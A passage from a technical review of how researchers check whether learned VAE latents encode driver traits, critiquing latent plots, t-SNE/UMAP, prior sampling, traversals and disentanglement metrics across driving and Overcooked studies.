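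These descriptions are more informative than the colours. They show that z encodes speed and whether there is a car in front, as well as aggressiveness. They also suggest that following distance separates the clusters. Average speed varies along the same diagonal in both clusters, so speed alone probably doesn't divide them, and one trajectory in the overlap has a following distance between those of a typical aggressive and a typical conservative car. Separation by following distance would make sense in a simulator without overtaking, where an aggressive driver stuck behind a slow one has to drive slowly but can still follow closely. However, eight hand-picked trajectories are weak evidence. Colouring the whole plot by following distance would have been a much better test.

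### Does z predict yielding?

In the VAE's training data, no driver yields to the self-driving car, and the simulator ties yielding to desired speed and gap. The plot would therefore look the same whether coloured by "yields", "keeps a longer gap" or "has a lower desired speed", so it cannot show which of these traits z tracks.

Liu and colleagues also used z to drive. They froze the encoder and trained a policy by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). The policy receives every car's position and its z, and chooses a target speed of 0, 0.5 or 3 metres per second. They tested it on 500 unseen cases, with three mixes of conservative and aggressive drivers. On average, its success rate was within 2% of a policy with access to the true labels. Removing the policy's attention mechanism, which weights the surrounding cars by importance, lowered the success rate by 3% to 14%.

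The policy also beat a pipeline that used a supervised trait classifier. The classifier was 96% accurate, but the pipeline's policy had been trained on true labels and failed easily when the classifier made a mistake. A policy without trait information also did worse, but this may be because it lacked information about speed. The policies observe positions but not speeds, and z contains information about speed.

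The driving test is stronger evidence than the plot, because other cars yielded to the self-driving car while the policy was training. The test shows that z predicts yielding in this simulator. But a z that encoded only following distance would also pass, since close followers there never yield. To separate the two explanations, the simulator would need some drivers who follow closely but yield, and others who hang back but don't. If the policy then pulled out in front of the drivers who hang back but don't yield, z would have been encoding following distance.

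### Clusters that the labels helped to make

Clusters are weaker evidence when the model used the labels in training. In *Learning Latent Traits for Simulated Cooperative Driving Tasks*, DeCastro, Gopinath and colleagues (2022) simulated four types of driver merging onto a motorway. Lisa is confident and attentive, Marge is cautious and attentive, Bart is confident and easily distracted, and Homer is cautious and easily distracted. The simulator makes drivers cautious by enlarging the surrounding cars in their perception by a factor of 9 instead of 3, so the cars seem closer. At each step, a driver who is paying attention has a 0.8 chance of becoming distracted if they are an easily distracted type, compared with 0.2 for the other types. A distracted driver repeats their last action.

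DeCastro and colleagues trained a two-dimensional z under three conditions: without labels, with labels for driver type, and with labels for whether the driver likes to receive help. In the labelled conditions, 20% of the data had labels. A contrastive term in the loss compares pairs of latent vectors a distance d apart. If their labels match, the penalty is d². If the labels differ, the penalty is (ε − d)² when d is less than a margin ε, and zero otherwise.

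They then measured the separation between the four types as the KL divergence averaged over pairs of types. The average was 435 without labels, 4,940 with type labels and 2,872 with preference labels, assuming their figure shows these conditions in the same order as their text.

The increase in divergence is weak evidence that labels helped the model discover the driver types, because it is nearly what the model was trained to produce. For two bell curves with the same spread σ and centres a distance d apart, the KL divergence is d²/(2σ²). The contrastive loss pushes different types apart, which raises d, and pulls each type together, which lowers σ. A sufficiently flexible encoder could even separate randomly labelled recordings by memorising them. A separate figure for drivers whose labels the loss never used would be better evidence, but DeCastro's team do not report one.

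An average over pairs can also be high when some types are not separated at all. By the formula above, two clusters with a divergence of 435 are almost 30 spreads apart, which is perfect separation. But the average could also be 435 if three of the four types lay exactly on top of one another and the fourth was far away, because three pairs would have a divergence of 870 and the other three would have 0.

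The type labels gave a similar result. This condition had the highest average, and the distractible drivers separated well from the attentive ones and from each other, but Lisa and Marge remained hard to tell apart. DeCastro and colleagues suspect that the merging scenario caused this. The failure is probably the most informative result of the three conditions, because the model could not separate Lisa from Marge even though the loss rewarded it for doing so. Presumably the two behaved too similarly.

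The condition without labels may still have used some label information, because the encoder averages over eight recordings with the same driver ID before it computes z, and the paper mentions no exception for this condition. For the preference labels, the simulator's designers assumed that cautious drivers welcome help, and set receptivity to 1.0 for Marge and Homer and 0.01 for Lisa and Bart. A plot coloured by preference for help would therefore look the same as one coloured by cautiousness.

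### Traits that vary by degrees

If a trait has only two classes, any axis that separates them is monotone. A continuous trait is a harder test because its intermediate values must also fall in order.

*Learning Representations that Enable Generalization in Assistive Tasks* (He, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) uses such a plot to test PALM, a method for robots that help people with limited movement. In the simpler of its two tasks, a robot arm has to move a simulated person to a target. Only the person knows the target's direction, an angle between −π and π. When the robot makes contact, the person pushes at right angles to that direction, with a strength that varies from person to person. The model learns the latent z by predicting the person's next movement from the last few steps.

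Since the trait is an angle, He and colleagues expected an ideal plot to show a ring, with a small blob in the middle for the moments before contact, when nobody can tell people apart. The shape changed with the KL weight, and a weight of 0.1 came closest to the ideal. This is a fair demonstration that the method can recover a known trait without seeing its labels. With real people, though, a researcher wouldn't know what shape to look for, so they couldn't choose the KL weight this way.

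A ring also shows that a trait can be readable from z without being monotone on any axis. Going round the ring, z1 and z2 each rise and then fall, but together they determine the angle. The colour scale in this plot runs from red at −π to blue at π, which are the same direction, so two people with nearly identical targets can appear in opposite colours, as if the ring had a break. A scale that returns to its starting colour would avoid this. For ordinary traits, an easier mistake to make is using a scale with abrupt steps, which can make a smooth gradient look like clusters.

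In comparisons with other methods, the look of a plot was loosely related to performance. Only PALM produced a ring, but all five methods led the robot to the right behaviour with people like those in training. The robot evidently had the information it needed even when it wasn't visible in the plot. When PALM was trained on three quarters of the circle and tested on the rest, it placed the new people roughly in the missing arc, but it earned 0.38 of the reward an all-knowing robot would earn, compared with 0.72 for familiar people.

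In *PeRP*, Hasan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) present a system that reduces congestion by advising one driver on speed. The trait has five grades, in which the driver departs from the advised speed by an average of −5, −2.5, 0, 2.5 or 5 metres per second. They trained a VAE on simulated trajectories from a set of 36,750, each two seconds long, and describe the clusters in their plot as "noticeably distinct with minor overlap". They give no classifier score and no analysis of the reconstructed trajectories, so the plot is the only evidence for their interpretation of z. With five grades, they could also have checked whether the clusters lie in order along a line, but they comment only on how distinct the clusters are.

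A more basic problem is that the encoder receives the car's speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap, but not the advised speed. A driver who is told "10" and subtracts 2.5 travels at 7.5 metres per second, and so does one who is told "5" and adds 2.5. The encoder can distinguish them only through the surrounding traffic, if at all, so the clusters may reflect speed relative to other cars rather than the driver's attitude to advice.

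The congestion results are poor evidence that the learned z is the trait, because the true trait helped the policy less than z did. Hasan and colleagues expected the policy with the true traits to perform best, but the policy with z did slightly better in all four settings. When the advice stayed fixed for ten seconds at a time, average speeds were 6.70 metres per second with z, 6.47 with the true trait and 6.58 with neither. They suspect that the policies explored differently during training. z may also contain useful recent history of the traffic, which a trait label does not.

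In a follow-up, *Cooperative Advisory Residual Policies for Congestion Mitigation*, Hasan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) argue that such a model can capture any trait that makes trajectories separable. This is reasonable, but it applies equally to anything else that does so, including traffic density. They also warn that one trait may dominate a shared latent, and train separate encoders for reaction time and for departure from the advice. Both encoders use the same kind of loss, so presumably the data determine which trait each one learns.

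ToMnet, the model in *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2018), predicts the behaviour of artificial agents and represents their lasting and passing states separately. One network encodes each of an agent's past episodes and adds the results into a character vector, while another encodes the current episode into a mental-state vector. This is closer to the distinction between trait and intent than a single z from one recording. However, because the first network adds up episodes, an agent with ten recorded episodes gets a character vector roughly ten times as long as the same agent with one. A plot that mixed agents with different numbers of episodes would therefore spread them out partly by that number.

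### What t-SNE and UMAP do to clusters

The z in PALM has four dimensions, and many latent vectors have far more, so plotting them on paper requires a projection. PCA projects them linearly, while the popular alternatives, t-SNE and UMAP, try to keep each point's near neighbours close. *Latent Space Cartography* points out that t-SNE and UMAP bring out clusters but can obscure linear relationships among points. They are therefore poorly suited to supporting a claim about a latent axis, which is a claim about a linear relationship.

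For each point, t-SNE gives every other point a weight of exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between the two, and scales these weights to sum to 1. It sets σ separately for each point so that all points have about the same effective number of neighbours. Then it arranges the points on the page so that weights calculated in a similar way from distances on the page match the original ones as closely as possible.

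*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) points out that adding a constant C to every squared distance leaves the plot unchanged. The constant multiplies all of a point's weights by exp(−C/2σ²), and dividing by their total cancels that factor.

Suppose drivers in the same class are a distance of 1 apart and drivers in different classes are 3 apart. The squared distances are 1 and 9. Adding 99 to each gives 100 and 108, which correspond to distances of 10 and 10.4. Drivers in different classes are now only 4% further apart than drivers in the same class, instead of three times as far apart, but t-SNE produces exactly the same plots. Bergam and colleagues prove that for every clustered dataset, there are datasets with arbitrarily weak clusters that produce the same plots. They constructed one for a real dataset of 2,638 cells, and its plot was practically indistinguishable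 from the original's.

Two datasets whose squared distances all agree to within 1% can also produce completely different t-SNE plots. In one experiment, adding a single point at the centre of two high-dimensional clusters destroyed the clusters in the plot. t-SNE also provably can't show one point as extremely far from all the others, and distant outliers often land inside the clusters. In a plot of driver latents, this could hide the unusual drivers that a self-driving car most needs to detect.

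The theorem is more relevant to latents with hundreds of numbers than to a z with four. An impostor may need almost as many dimensions as there are data points, so the theorem does not directly undermine plots of such a short z. But in many high-dimensional datasets all the distances are nearly equal, and Bergam and colleagues find that t-SNE is unstable on such data.

Biologists use UMAP heavily to display cell types. *All the single cells* (2024), a guide to methods for studying individual cells, warns that each run can give a slightly different picture and that the distances between cell types are meaningless. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) advises researchers to validate by experiment whatever they find in a UMAP plot. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2025) reviews 136 papers to check how common it is to use these methods to study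 relations between clusters, a misuse it describes as frequent. The version published in 2026 adds that both methods separate clusters well but preserve distances between points poorly. So a UMAP plot that shows moderate drivers between calm and aggressive ones is not evidence that z places them there.

A plot of latents can suggest that z1 tracks aggressiveness, but the same plot can't then serve as an independent test of that idea. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers often use such plots both to explore data and to confirm hypotheses, in ways that may lead to bias.

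### Better plots at little cost

The easiest way to improve such a plot is to recolour it by mean gap, mean speed, recording length or traffic density, which takes minutes once the recordings are encoded. If several colourings show equally clear patterns, the original doesn't show that the latents track the trait in particular.

Plotting z1 against the gap for one class at a time can show whether z1 tracks anything besides the gap. Suppose that within each class, aggressive and conservative, z1 rises by 1 for every extra 0.1 metres of gap. The average gaps of the two classes, 0.4 and 0.6 metres, differ by 0.2 metres, so the gap alone predicts that the clusters will be 2 units apart. If they are, the difference in gap accounts for the whole separation. If they are 5 units apart, z1 also depends on something else that differs between the classes.

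In a simulator, the researcher can also replace the classes with continuous traits, drawing desired speed, gap and willingness to yield independently of one another for each driver. This would remove the correlation between traits that makes the T-junction plot ambiguous. It would also fill the space between the clusters, so readers could see whether z changes steadily.

In plots of large datasets, points cover one another, and the class drawn last can hide the other. A third of Liu and colleagues' trajectories, for example, is about 232,000 points, far too many to see individually. A classifier with 98.08% accuracy would misclassify about 4,450 of them. Depending on the drawing order, these could look like a substantial overlap between the classes or disappear. Drawing the points in random order, making them transparent or giving each class its own panel would solve this.

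Training the model several times with different random starting weights shows whether the clusters appear regularly. The plots will probably differ in orientation, which matters only if the claim is specifically about z1. The researcher should include plots from all the runs, because the best run alone doesn't show how often the clusters failed to appear.

Finally, a plot of the output of an untrained encoder, with its random starting weights, gives a useful comparison. If gaps are spread evenly over 0.3 to 0.5 metres for aggressive drivers and 0.5 to 0.7 for conservative ones, the class averages are about three and a half standard deviations apart. Multiplying the gap by any random weight scales the difference between the averages and the spread within each class equally, so an untrained axis will also separate the classes unless other inputs outweigh the gap. If the untrained plot separates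 the classes as well as the trained one, they were already easy to tell apart in the recordings, and the clusters are no evidence that training found the trait.

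## Behaviour generated from the latents: sampling from the prior and moving one axis

A coloured plot tests only the encoder. To find out whether z affects behaviour, a researcher has to run the decoder, and two methods are common. In prior sampling, the researcher draws values of z from the prior and decodes each one into a simulated driver. If z encodes driving style, these drivers should differ from one another roughly as real drivers do. In a traversal, the researcher changes one axis step by step, holds the others fixed and decodes each step. If z1 tracks aggressiveness, the drivers should become steadily more aggressive.

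### Four classes of driver on an oval track

Morton and Kochenderfer used a version of the second check. They simulated 33 cars at a time on an oval racetrack, with four classes of driver:

| Class | Desired speed (m/s) | Minimum gap (m) | Desired time gap (s) | Maximum acceleration (m/s²) | Comfortable braking (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 10 | 5 | 1.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Tailgater | 15 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
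| Speeder | 30 | 5 | 1.75 | 5 | 5 |
| Aggressive | 30 | 1 | 0.25 | 5 | 5 |

Each car's desired speed also varied randomly around its class value, with a standard deviation of 1 metre per second. The model's z had two dimensions, mainly because two are easy to plot, though one or three dimensions worked about as well.

For the plot, they ran new simulations in which every car on the track belonged to the same class, so that no aggressive driver would be stuck behind a passive one. The four classes occupied largely distinct regions, and the two fast classes were clearly separated from the two slow ones. From this plot they picked z1 values of −1, 0, 1.5 and 2 to represent the four classes, and they set z2 to 0 throughout.

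The driving policy then ran 100 times at each setting, for five seconds, on a straight road with no car in front. Starting speeds came from the same distribution each time, centred on 20 metres per second. After five seconds, the passive cars were travelling at about 10 metres per second and the tailgaters at about 15. The speeder and aggressive cars both ended close to 30, with the aggressive cars slightly faster. Since only z differed between settings, this is good evidence that the decoder uses z.

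In a second test, they placed another car 8 metres ahead, with a desired speed of 20 metres per second. Cars with the aggressive setting ended up much closer to it than cars with the speeder setting did. Both classes have a desired speed of 30 metres per second, so a latent that encoded only desired speed could not have produced the difference.

This test is less informative about the slow classes. Passive drivers and tailgaters want to travel at 10 and 15 metres per second, so they would drop back from a leader travelling at 20 whatever gap they prefer. A leader travelling at 8 would have shown whether the tailgater setting produces tailgating.

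The plot suggests that the slow classes lie towards one end of z1 and the fast classes towards the other. If so, each end has one class that follows closely and one that hangs back, and the preferred gap can't rise or fall steadily from −1 to 2, whatever the order within each pair. So z1 may be a reasonable axis for speed, but it is not a monotone axis for tailgating, and calling it "aggressiveness" would hide this.

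Four settings are also too few to show how speed changes between them. No driver in the training data wants to travel at around 22 metres per second, so as z1 moves from 0 to 1.5, speed might climb gradually from 15 to 30 or jump between them. Only a finer traversal would show which.

### When the prior misses the encoded drivers

Morton and Kochenderfer suggest filling a simulated road with varied traffic by drawing a z from the prior for each car. They say this works if the learned encodings approximately match the prior. Their experiment doesn't test whether the encodings match, because they took the four z values from the labelled plot rather than from the prior.

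Even a fairly good match could distort the mix of drivers. Suppose that z1 alone decides the class, and that each sampled car behaves like the nearest of the four settings. If z1 is drawn from a standard normal, about 31% of cars would behave like the setting at −1, 46% like the one at 0, 19% like the one at 1.5 and 4% like the one at 2. If the classes were equally common in training, the last one should make up 25% of the simulated drivers.

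The mismatch can be much worse. Suppose a model places conservative drivers around z1 = −3 and aggressive drivers around +3, each cluster with a standard deviation of 0.3. A draw from a standard normal lands within two standard deviations of either centre (|z1| between 2.4 and 3.6) only about 1.6% of the time. Out of 1,000 sampled drivers, about 16 would come from regions where the decoder had much training, and nearly all the rest would come from the gap between the clusters.

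The decoder still produces some behaviour for those values. That behaviour might be erratic, or it might be moderate driving. If it is moderate, the researcher could wrongly conclude that the population includes moderate drivers. A plot of the same model would look excellent, with two tight, perfectly separated clusters.

How far training discourages this depends on the KL weight. The 5 × 10⁻⁸ that Liu and colleagues used barely discourages it, so anyone who wants to generate drivers from such a model should first check where the encodings lie. At Morton and Kochenderfer's weight of 0.05, a posterior centred on 3 with a spread of 0.3 adds 0.26 to the loss. Their weight is also effectively larger than 0.05, because they average the reconstruction term over 50 time steps instead of summing it. A weight of 0.05 on the average is equivalent to 2.5 on the sum, where the ordinary value is 1. This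 makes their condition more plausible for their own model, but it still needs to be checked.

Hoffman and Johnson (2016), in *ELBO surgery*, measured the mismatch in ordinary VAEs trained on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. The KL divergence between the aggregated posterior and the prior was 0.21 with two latent dimensions, 8.35 with ten and 9.53 with twenty. The two clusters at −3 and +3 would give about 4.6. With ten or more dimensions, z also carried nearly as much information as it could about which image had been encoded, so the individual posteriors hardly overlapped. In a poster on the same work, Hoffman and Johnson (2016) explain that filling a large space with many small blobs gets harder as the number of dimensions grows.

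A low divergence doesn't rule out holes. If a region contains none of the encodings but a share m of the prior, the divergence is at least −ln(1 − m). A divergence of 0.21 is therefore compatible with an empty region that receives up to 19% of the prior draws. *D2C* (2021), a paper on an image generator, makes the general point that holes can remain even when training brings the divergence reasonably low.

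The simplest way around the problem is to pick a recording at random, encode it and draw z from its posterior, which amounts to sampling from the aggregated posterior. Each draw takes only one pass through the encoder, because sampling doesn't require calculating the aggregated posterior's density. *Demystifying Variational Diffusion Models* (2024) notes that using the aggregated posterior as the prior usually takes too much computation, but this is because calculating the density involves the whole dataset. The drawback of sampling this way is that when the posteriors are narrow, the generated drivers are very similar to the recorded ones.

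Another option is to fit a better prior. *Resampled Priors for Variational Autoencoders* learns to reject draws that are unlikely under the aggregated posterior. *Learning Energy-based Variational Latent Prior for VAEs* (2025) fits a new prior after training the VAE. In its image experiments, the new prior helped most at low KL weights, where the holes are worst, and made little difference at very high weights.

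Raising the KL weight closes holes too, but it risks posterior collapse. A fully collapsed model matches the prior perfectly, but all its sampled drivers behave alike. *Improving Variational Autoencoders with Density Gap-based Regularization* (2022) found the same trade-off in text models, where ordinary VAEs had no holes but VAEs with existing remedies for collapse did. So a good match with the prior is reassuring only if the sampled behaviour also varies.

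### Codes that training forces the policy to use

*InfoGAIL* (Li, Song and Ermon, 2017) avoids the mismatch by drawing the latent from the prior during training. Its driving policy receives a camera image, data about the car and a code c, which has two possible values. Each simulated drive uses one randomly chosen value of c throughout, so the policy is trained with both.

Two other networks score the policy's driving. One learns to distinguish it from human driving, and the other learns to predict c from what the car did. The policy scores well when the first network misclassifies its driving as human and the second predicts c accurately. Without the second network, the policy's driving would not have to depend on c.

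The researchers collected two sets of 80 short human drives in a racing simulator. In one set, drivers took a bend on the inside or outside lane, and in the other they passed a car on the left or right. By the end of training, each code produced one manoeuvre, with a few exceptions. A model trained without the code mixed the two ways of passing, overtaking on the right and then swinging suddenly to the left.

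Training directly rewards the two codes leading to different behaviour, so that difference is weak evidence. Its match with the difference between the human drives is more informative. On moments from those drives, the guessing network identified the side of passing correctly 81.9% of the time, compared with 50% for chance, 55.4% for a standard clustering method and 90.8% for a network trained with labels.

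The conditions favoured this result, though, because the researchers had selected drives with two distinct manoeuvres and given the code two values. Passing on the left is also an intent rather than a lasting trait, so the experiment doesn't show that such codes would capture a trait.

In the study's small traversal, the policy was given a code halfway between the two values, which it had never received before, and produced a path between the inside and outside lanes. That is sensible on a bend, but a path halfway between passing on the left and passing on the right would lead into the car in front. It is reasonable to expect aggressiveness to change smoothly along a latent axis, but some other differences between people have no usable middle.

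### Sampled partners in a cooking game

Sampling can be useful even when nobody can say what the axes represent. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses it to train an artificial teammate for Overcooked, a game in which two players must cook in a shared kitchen without getting in each other's way. The method, GAMMA, trains a VAE on recorded games. The encoder compresses a player's behaviour into a vector z of 16 numbers, and the decoder predicts the player's next action from z and the game so far. For each practice game, GAMMA draws a new z from the prior and uses the decoder as the partner. The teammate learns by trial and error to play well with all these partners.

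They tested the teammates on two kitchen layouts with 80 people recruited online. The table compares the average team scores of teammates that practised with an original set of partners and teammates that practised with partners GAMMA generated from the same data. FCP, MEP and CoMeDi are methods for producing varied artificial players.

| Source of partners | Counter Circuit: original → generated | Multi-strategy Counter: original → generated |
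|---|---|---|
| FCP | 26 → 58 | 34 → 65 |
| CoMeDi | 57 → 72 | 27 → 35 |
| MEP | 76 → 81 | 64 → 88 |
| Imitation of human games | 54 → 60 | 85 → 78 |

Generated partners helped in most cases. The gain with MEP on Counter Circuit was not statistically significant, and neither was the loss with human data on the other layout.

A further version draws partners from a normal distribution centred on the average z of a small set of human games. This version scored highest, with 91 and 93. Liang and colleagues report gains of 60% and 43% over the most competitive alternatives, but the scores they list imply gains of 20% and 9%, and the second is not significant (p = 0.426). They also retrained the VAE on the human games for this version, so the choice of sampling region may not account for all the improvement.

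Only the region's centre is fitted to people; its standard deviation stays at 1 on every axis. If human players' encodings had a standard deviation of 0.3 on each of the 16 axes, they would typically lie about 1.2 from the centre, while the sampled partners would lie about 4 away. Many of the "human-centred" partners could then be unlike any person in the data.

GAMMA's prior samples probably fall between encodings too, so the partners it generated were not simply copies of players in the data. Liang and colleagues aimed for an average KL of 32 for most of their models. If that figure is in nats per encoded stretch of play, covering the prior completely would take at least e³², or about 79 trillion, posteriors. The training games contain at most 56 million stretches, even if each time step for each player starts a new one. These gaps may be harmless, because a decoder can often interpolate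 between neighbouring encodings. Judging by the scores, it seems to have done so well enough to be useful.

Interpolation didn't produce a strategy that was missing from the original players' games. On Multi-strategy Counter, players can make onion soup or tomato soup. The CoMeDi players never learned to use tomatoes, and neither did the teammate trained on partners generated from their games.

TALENTS, which builds on GAMMA, samples from regions of the latent space that contain encodings (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025, *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*). It sorts the encoded behaviour into clusters, fits a normal distribution to each and draws practice partners from those distributions. During training, the teammate is given the cluster its partner came from.

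With a new partner, TALENTS has to work out the partner's cluster during play. It uses the decoder to predict the partner's next action under each cluster, then gives more weight to clusters whose predictions were right. It also returns a little weight to all the clusters at every step, so it can adapt if the partner changes strategy. It could instead encode the partner's recent actions, but *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), a longer account of the method, warns that this can be brittle with people, whose play differs from the training data.

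In a study with 119 participants, TALENTS achieved significantly higher team scores than both a GAMMA teammate and a simpler teammate that practised directly with the original partners. Participants also rated TALENTS higher than the simpler teammate for fluency and trust. In games between artificial players, TALENTS did worse than the simpler teammate on a layout with a rigid division of labour, scoring 28 against 70 in the shorter paper.

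Neither method tests what a particular axis means. Their team scores show that the generated partners were varied and realistic enough to practise with, but that could be true even if the latent space were thoroughly rotated. In a preliminary experiment, Liang and colleagues gave the teammate its partner's inferred z. The teammate learned faster, but its performance fell with further training, which they attribute to overfitting to the encoder.

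### What the decoder cannot settle

Sampled drivers can differ for reasons other than z. A policy that outputs probabilities can behave differently on two runs with the same z, and different starting traffic can also change behaviour. To isolate the effect of z, a researcher can run each sampled z many times from the same set of starting scenes and average the results for each z. The variance of these averages is the part due to z, though with few runs some of it is noise. The four average speeds in Morton and Kochenderfer's first test, roughly 10, 15, 30 and 30 metres per second, have a variance of about 80. If speeds at a single setting of z had a standard deviation of 2 metres per second, their variance would be 4, and z would account for about 95% of the total.

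Even then, the encoder could misplace real drivers on z1. Fog makes almost everyone slow down and leave a longer gap, so an encoder might place all drivers recorded in fog at the cautious end. The decoder would still generate the same cautious and aggressive drivers, so no traversal would reveal the mistake. Encoding the generated drives and checking whether the original z comes back would show only that the encoder and decoder are consistent with each other.

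A better check is to encode recordings that weren't used in training and compare the generated behaviour with what the drivers did. Morton and Kochenderfer did this with 1,000 five-second trajectories. Their policy predicted speeds more accurately than either a policy without z or one with a memory of the previous five seconds. The comparison favoured z, because the encoder had already processed the trajectory that the policy then had to reproduce.

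The policy was less successful at reproducing how close cars came to hitting the one in front. Its distribution of this measure diverged from the test data by 0.064, compared with 0.039 for the policy without z and 0.013 for a policy given the true class. All of these divergences are small, but collision risk is at least as relevant as speed for a latent that is supposed to represent aggressiveness.

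Traversals don't solve the rotation problem either. If a rotated axis mixed close following with a preference for speed, a traversal along it would look like a convincing scale of aggressiveness.

The effect of z1 may also depend on where the other axes are fixed. Raising it might shorten the gap when z2 = 0 and do nothing when z2 = 2, so a traversal from a single starting point is not enough. Holding the other axes fixed can also produce latent points far from those of any encoded driver. Suppose z1 and z2 each have mean 0 and variance 1 in the encoded data, but correlate at 0.9. Drivers with z1 = 2 then have a mean z2 of about 1.8, with a standard deviation of 0.44. A traversal that reaches z1 = 2 with z2 still at 0 is about four standard deviations below that mean. Checking the mean and variance of each axis separately would not detect this problem.

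### Replacing chosen examples with statistics

For a published traversal, the researcher usually chooses which axis to show, how far to move it, where to start and which of the resulting drives to display. Someone who makes these choices after seeing the results can produce a persuasive figure from a weak effect. Suppose raising z1 shortens the following distance for only 60% of starting points. Three starting points chosen at random would all show the effect about 22% of the time, but a researcher who looks through a hundred will easily find three that do.

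The choice of axis causes a similar problem. If each of 16 axes independently has a 5% chance of seeming to track aggressiveness by luck, there is a 56% chance that at least one will.

Morton and Kochenderfer avoided part of this problem by showing the distribution of speeds and gaps over 100 runs at each setting, instead of a few good examples, but they still chose the settings by looking at the labelled plot. Li and colleagues disclosed a milder choice in a test with three kinds of circular path. They matched the colours of the codes to those of the expert paths for display. This does no harm here because the numbering of the codes is arbitrary, but readers need to know about it.

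In a fuller test, the researcher would choose the measure in advance, such as the average time gap behind a slow leader. They would draw several hundred starting values of z from the aggregated posterior, raise z1 by the same amount in each, and run the decoder before and after the change in identical traffic. They would then report the average change with its uncertainty, and the share of cases in which the gap grew instead of shrinking. Repeating this for every axis, and for other measures such as speed and acceleration, would show whether z1 changes following distance specifically or everything at once. The researcher would also need human judges to find out whether people would describe the change as more aggressive.

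The report should also count failed runs. Morton and Kochenderfer restricted their tests to straight roads and switched off steering because small errors in a driving policy build up, and a car that leaves the road may behave erratically. In longer or more varied tests, some cars will crash. If cars crash more often at the aggressive settings and the researcher discards those runs, the remaining runs will make those settings look safer than they are.

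## Numerical measures of the match between a latent and a trait

When true labels are available, a researcher can measure how well a latent matches a trait instead of judging it from a plot or a set of generated drives. Several common measures test different claims among the five set out earlier (readable, on one axis, monotone, exclusive and used), so a latent can score perfectly on one and zero on another.

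### One axis, or the whole of z

The simplest measure is the correlation between one axis and the trait a:

r = cov(z1, a) / (sd(z1) × sd(a)).

The square of the Pearson correlation r between the latent z1 and the trait is the share of the trait's variance that a straight line in z1 accounts for. A high r is good evidence that z1 carries information about the trait, but weaker evidence that z1 rises with it over the whole range. Suppose aggressiveness is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and z1 equals it up to 0.7 and then stays at 0.7. The correlation is still 0.97, although z1 is the same for the most aggressive 30% of drivers. A scatter plot would show the flat stretch.

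A probe uses all the axes together. For a continuous trait, researchers usually report

R² = 1 − (the probe's squared error) / (the squared error from always guessing the average).

For a trait with two classes, researchers report accuracy or the AUC, the area under a curve that plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate. The AUC equals the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random person with the trait than to a random person without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If 80% of people are introverts, a probe that labels everyone an introvert has an accuracy of 80% but an AUC of 0.5.

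A good probe score is evidence only that the trait can be read from the latent representation. It is more informative when compared with the score of the best single axis. After the 45-degree rotation described earlier, a linear probe has an R² of 1, while each axis alone accounts for half the variance in the trait.

### Mutual information, disentanglement and completeness

Mutual information, I(z1; a), is the amount by which knowing z1 reduces uncertainty about a. It is zero if the two are independent, and it equals the entropy of the trait, H(a), if z1 determines the trait completely. The mutual information gap (MIG) compares the two axes that carry the most information about a trait:

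MIG = [I(best axis; a) − I(second-best axis; a)] / H(a).

Researchers average this gap over all the labelled traits. A score of 1 means that, for each trait, one axis determines it and no other axis carries any information about it. The MIG therefore tests whether a single axis captures a trait, but not whether that axis captures only that trait. Suppose drivers are calm or aggressive, and independently slow or fast. If z1 takes a different value for each of the four combinations and z2 is noise, z1 determines both traits and the MIG is 1. The MIG also ignores order, so the score doesn't fall if an axis puts moderate drivers above aggressive ones.

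The mutual information gap (MIG) needs a lot of labelled data. Locatello and colleagues estimated it by sorting 10,000 points into 20 bins along each axis. With 200 labelled drivers, each bin would hold ten on average, and an axis of pure noise would appear to carry about 0.07 bits of information on a two-class trait.

Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, introduced three scores that separate the claims more clearly. They train a regression to predict each trait from z and record the importance Rij of each axis i for predicting each trait j.

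- *Disentanglement* of axis i is 1 + Σj Pij log Pij, where Pij is Rij divided by the axis's total importance over all traits. The base of the logarithm is the number of traits.
- *Completeness* of trait j is 1 + Σi Qij log Qij, where Qij is Rij divided by the trait's total over all axes. The base is the number of axes.
- *Informativeness* is the regression's prediction error, so lower is better.

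An axis has a disentanglement of 1 if it matters for only one trait and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall score weights each axis by its share of the total importance, so unused axes hardly count. An axis's score falls quickly when it also matters for a second trait. With two traits, an axis with 90% of its importance for aggressiveness and 10% for speed preference scores only 0.53.

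The scores, like probe accuracy, depend on the kind of regression. Eastwood and Williams tested several models on computer-drawn images of a teapot that varied in two angles and three colour values. With a linear regression, an ordinary VAE scored 0.67 for disentanglement and a β-VAE scored 0.66. With a random forest, which averages many decision trees, the same latents scored 0.86 for the VAE and 0.90 for the β-VAE.

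A bigger limitation for driving studies is that the disentanglement score covers only labelled factors. If a study labels aggressiveness and speed preference but not road openness, an axis that mixes aggressiveness with road openness can get a perfect score. If it labels only aggressiveness, the score is undefined because it uses a logarithm to base 1. Eastwood and Williams add that when the data do not determine the rotation of the latents, disentanglement and completeness depend on an arbitrary choice of rotation, and only informativeness remains valid.

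| Measure | Claim it tests | What could still score well |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with one axis | One axis; roughly monotone | An axis that goes flat for the most aggressive drivers |
| Probe on all of z; informativeness | Readable | A latent space in which every axis mixes all the traits |
| MIG; completeness | One axis | An axis that also carries other traits, or has the trait out of order |
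| Disentanglement | Exclusive | An axis that mixes the trait with something unlabelled |

None of these measures runs the decoder, so none of them tests whether the model uses the trait.

### How much the scores depend on luck

Locatello and colleagues trained 12,600 models, one for every combination of six kinds of VAE, six regularisation strengths, 50 random seeds and seven image datasets. A seed fixes the random starting weights and the other random choices in training. They scored the models on six measures, including the MIG and the disentanglement score.

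Five of the six measures tended to rank the models similarly. They agreed strongly on three versions of one simple dataset but only mildly on the other four datasets. The sixth measure, Modularity, uses mutual information to check whether each axis depends on only one factor, and its rankings did not follow the others. The MIG and the disentanglement score agreed closely even though they measure different properties, so models with one property usually had the other. Because agreement between the measures varied across image datasets, a researcher can't assume that the two properties will also occur together in driving data.

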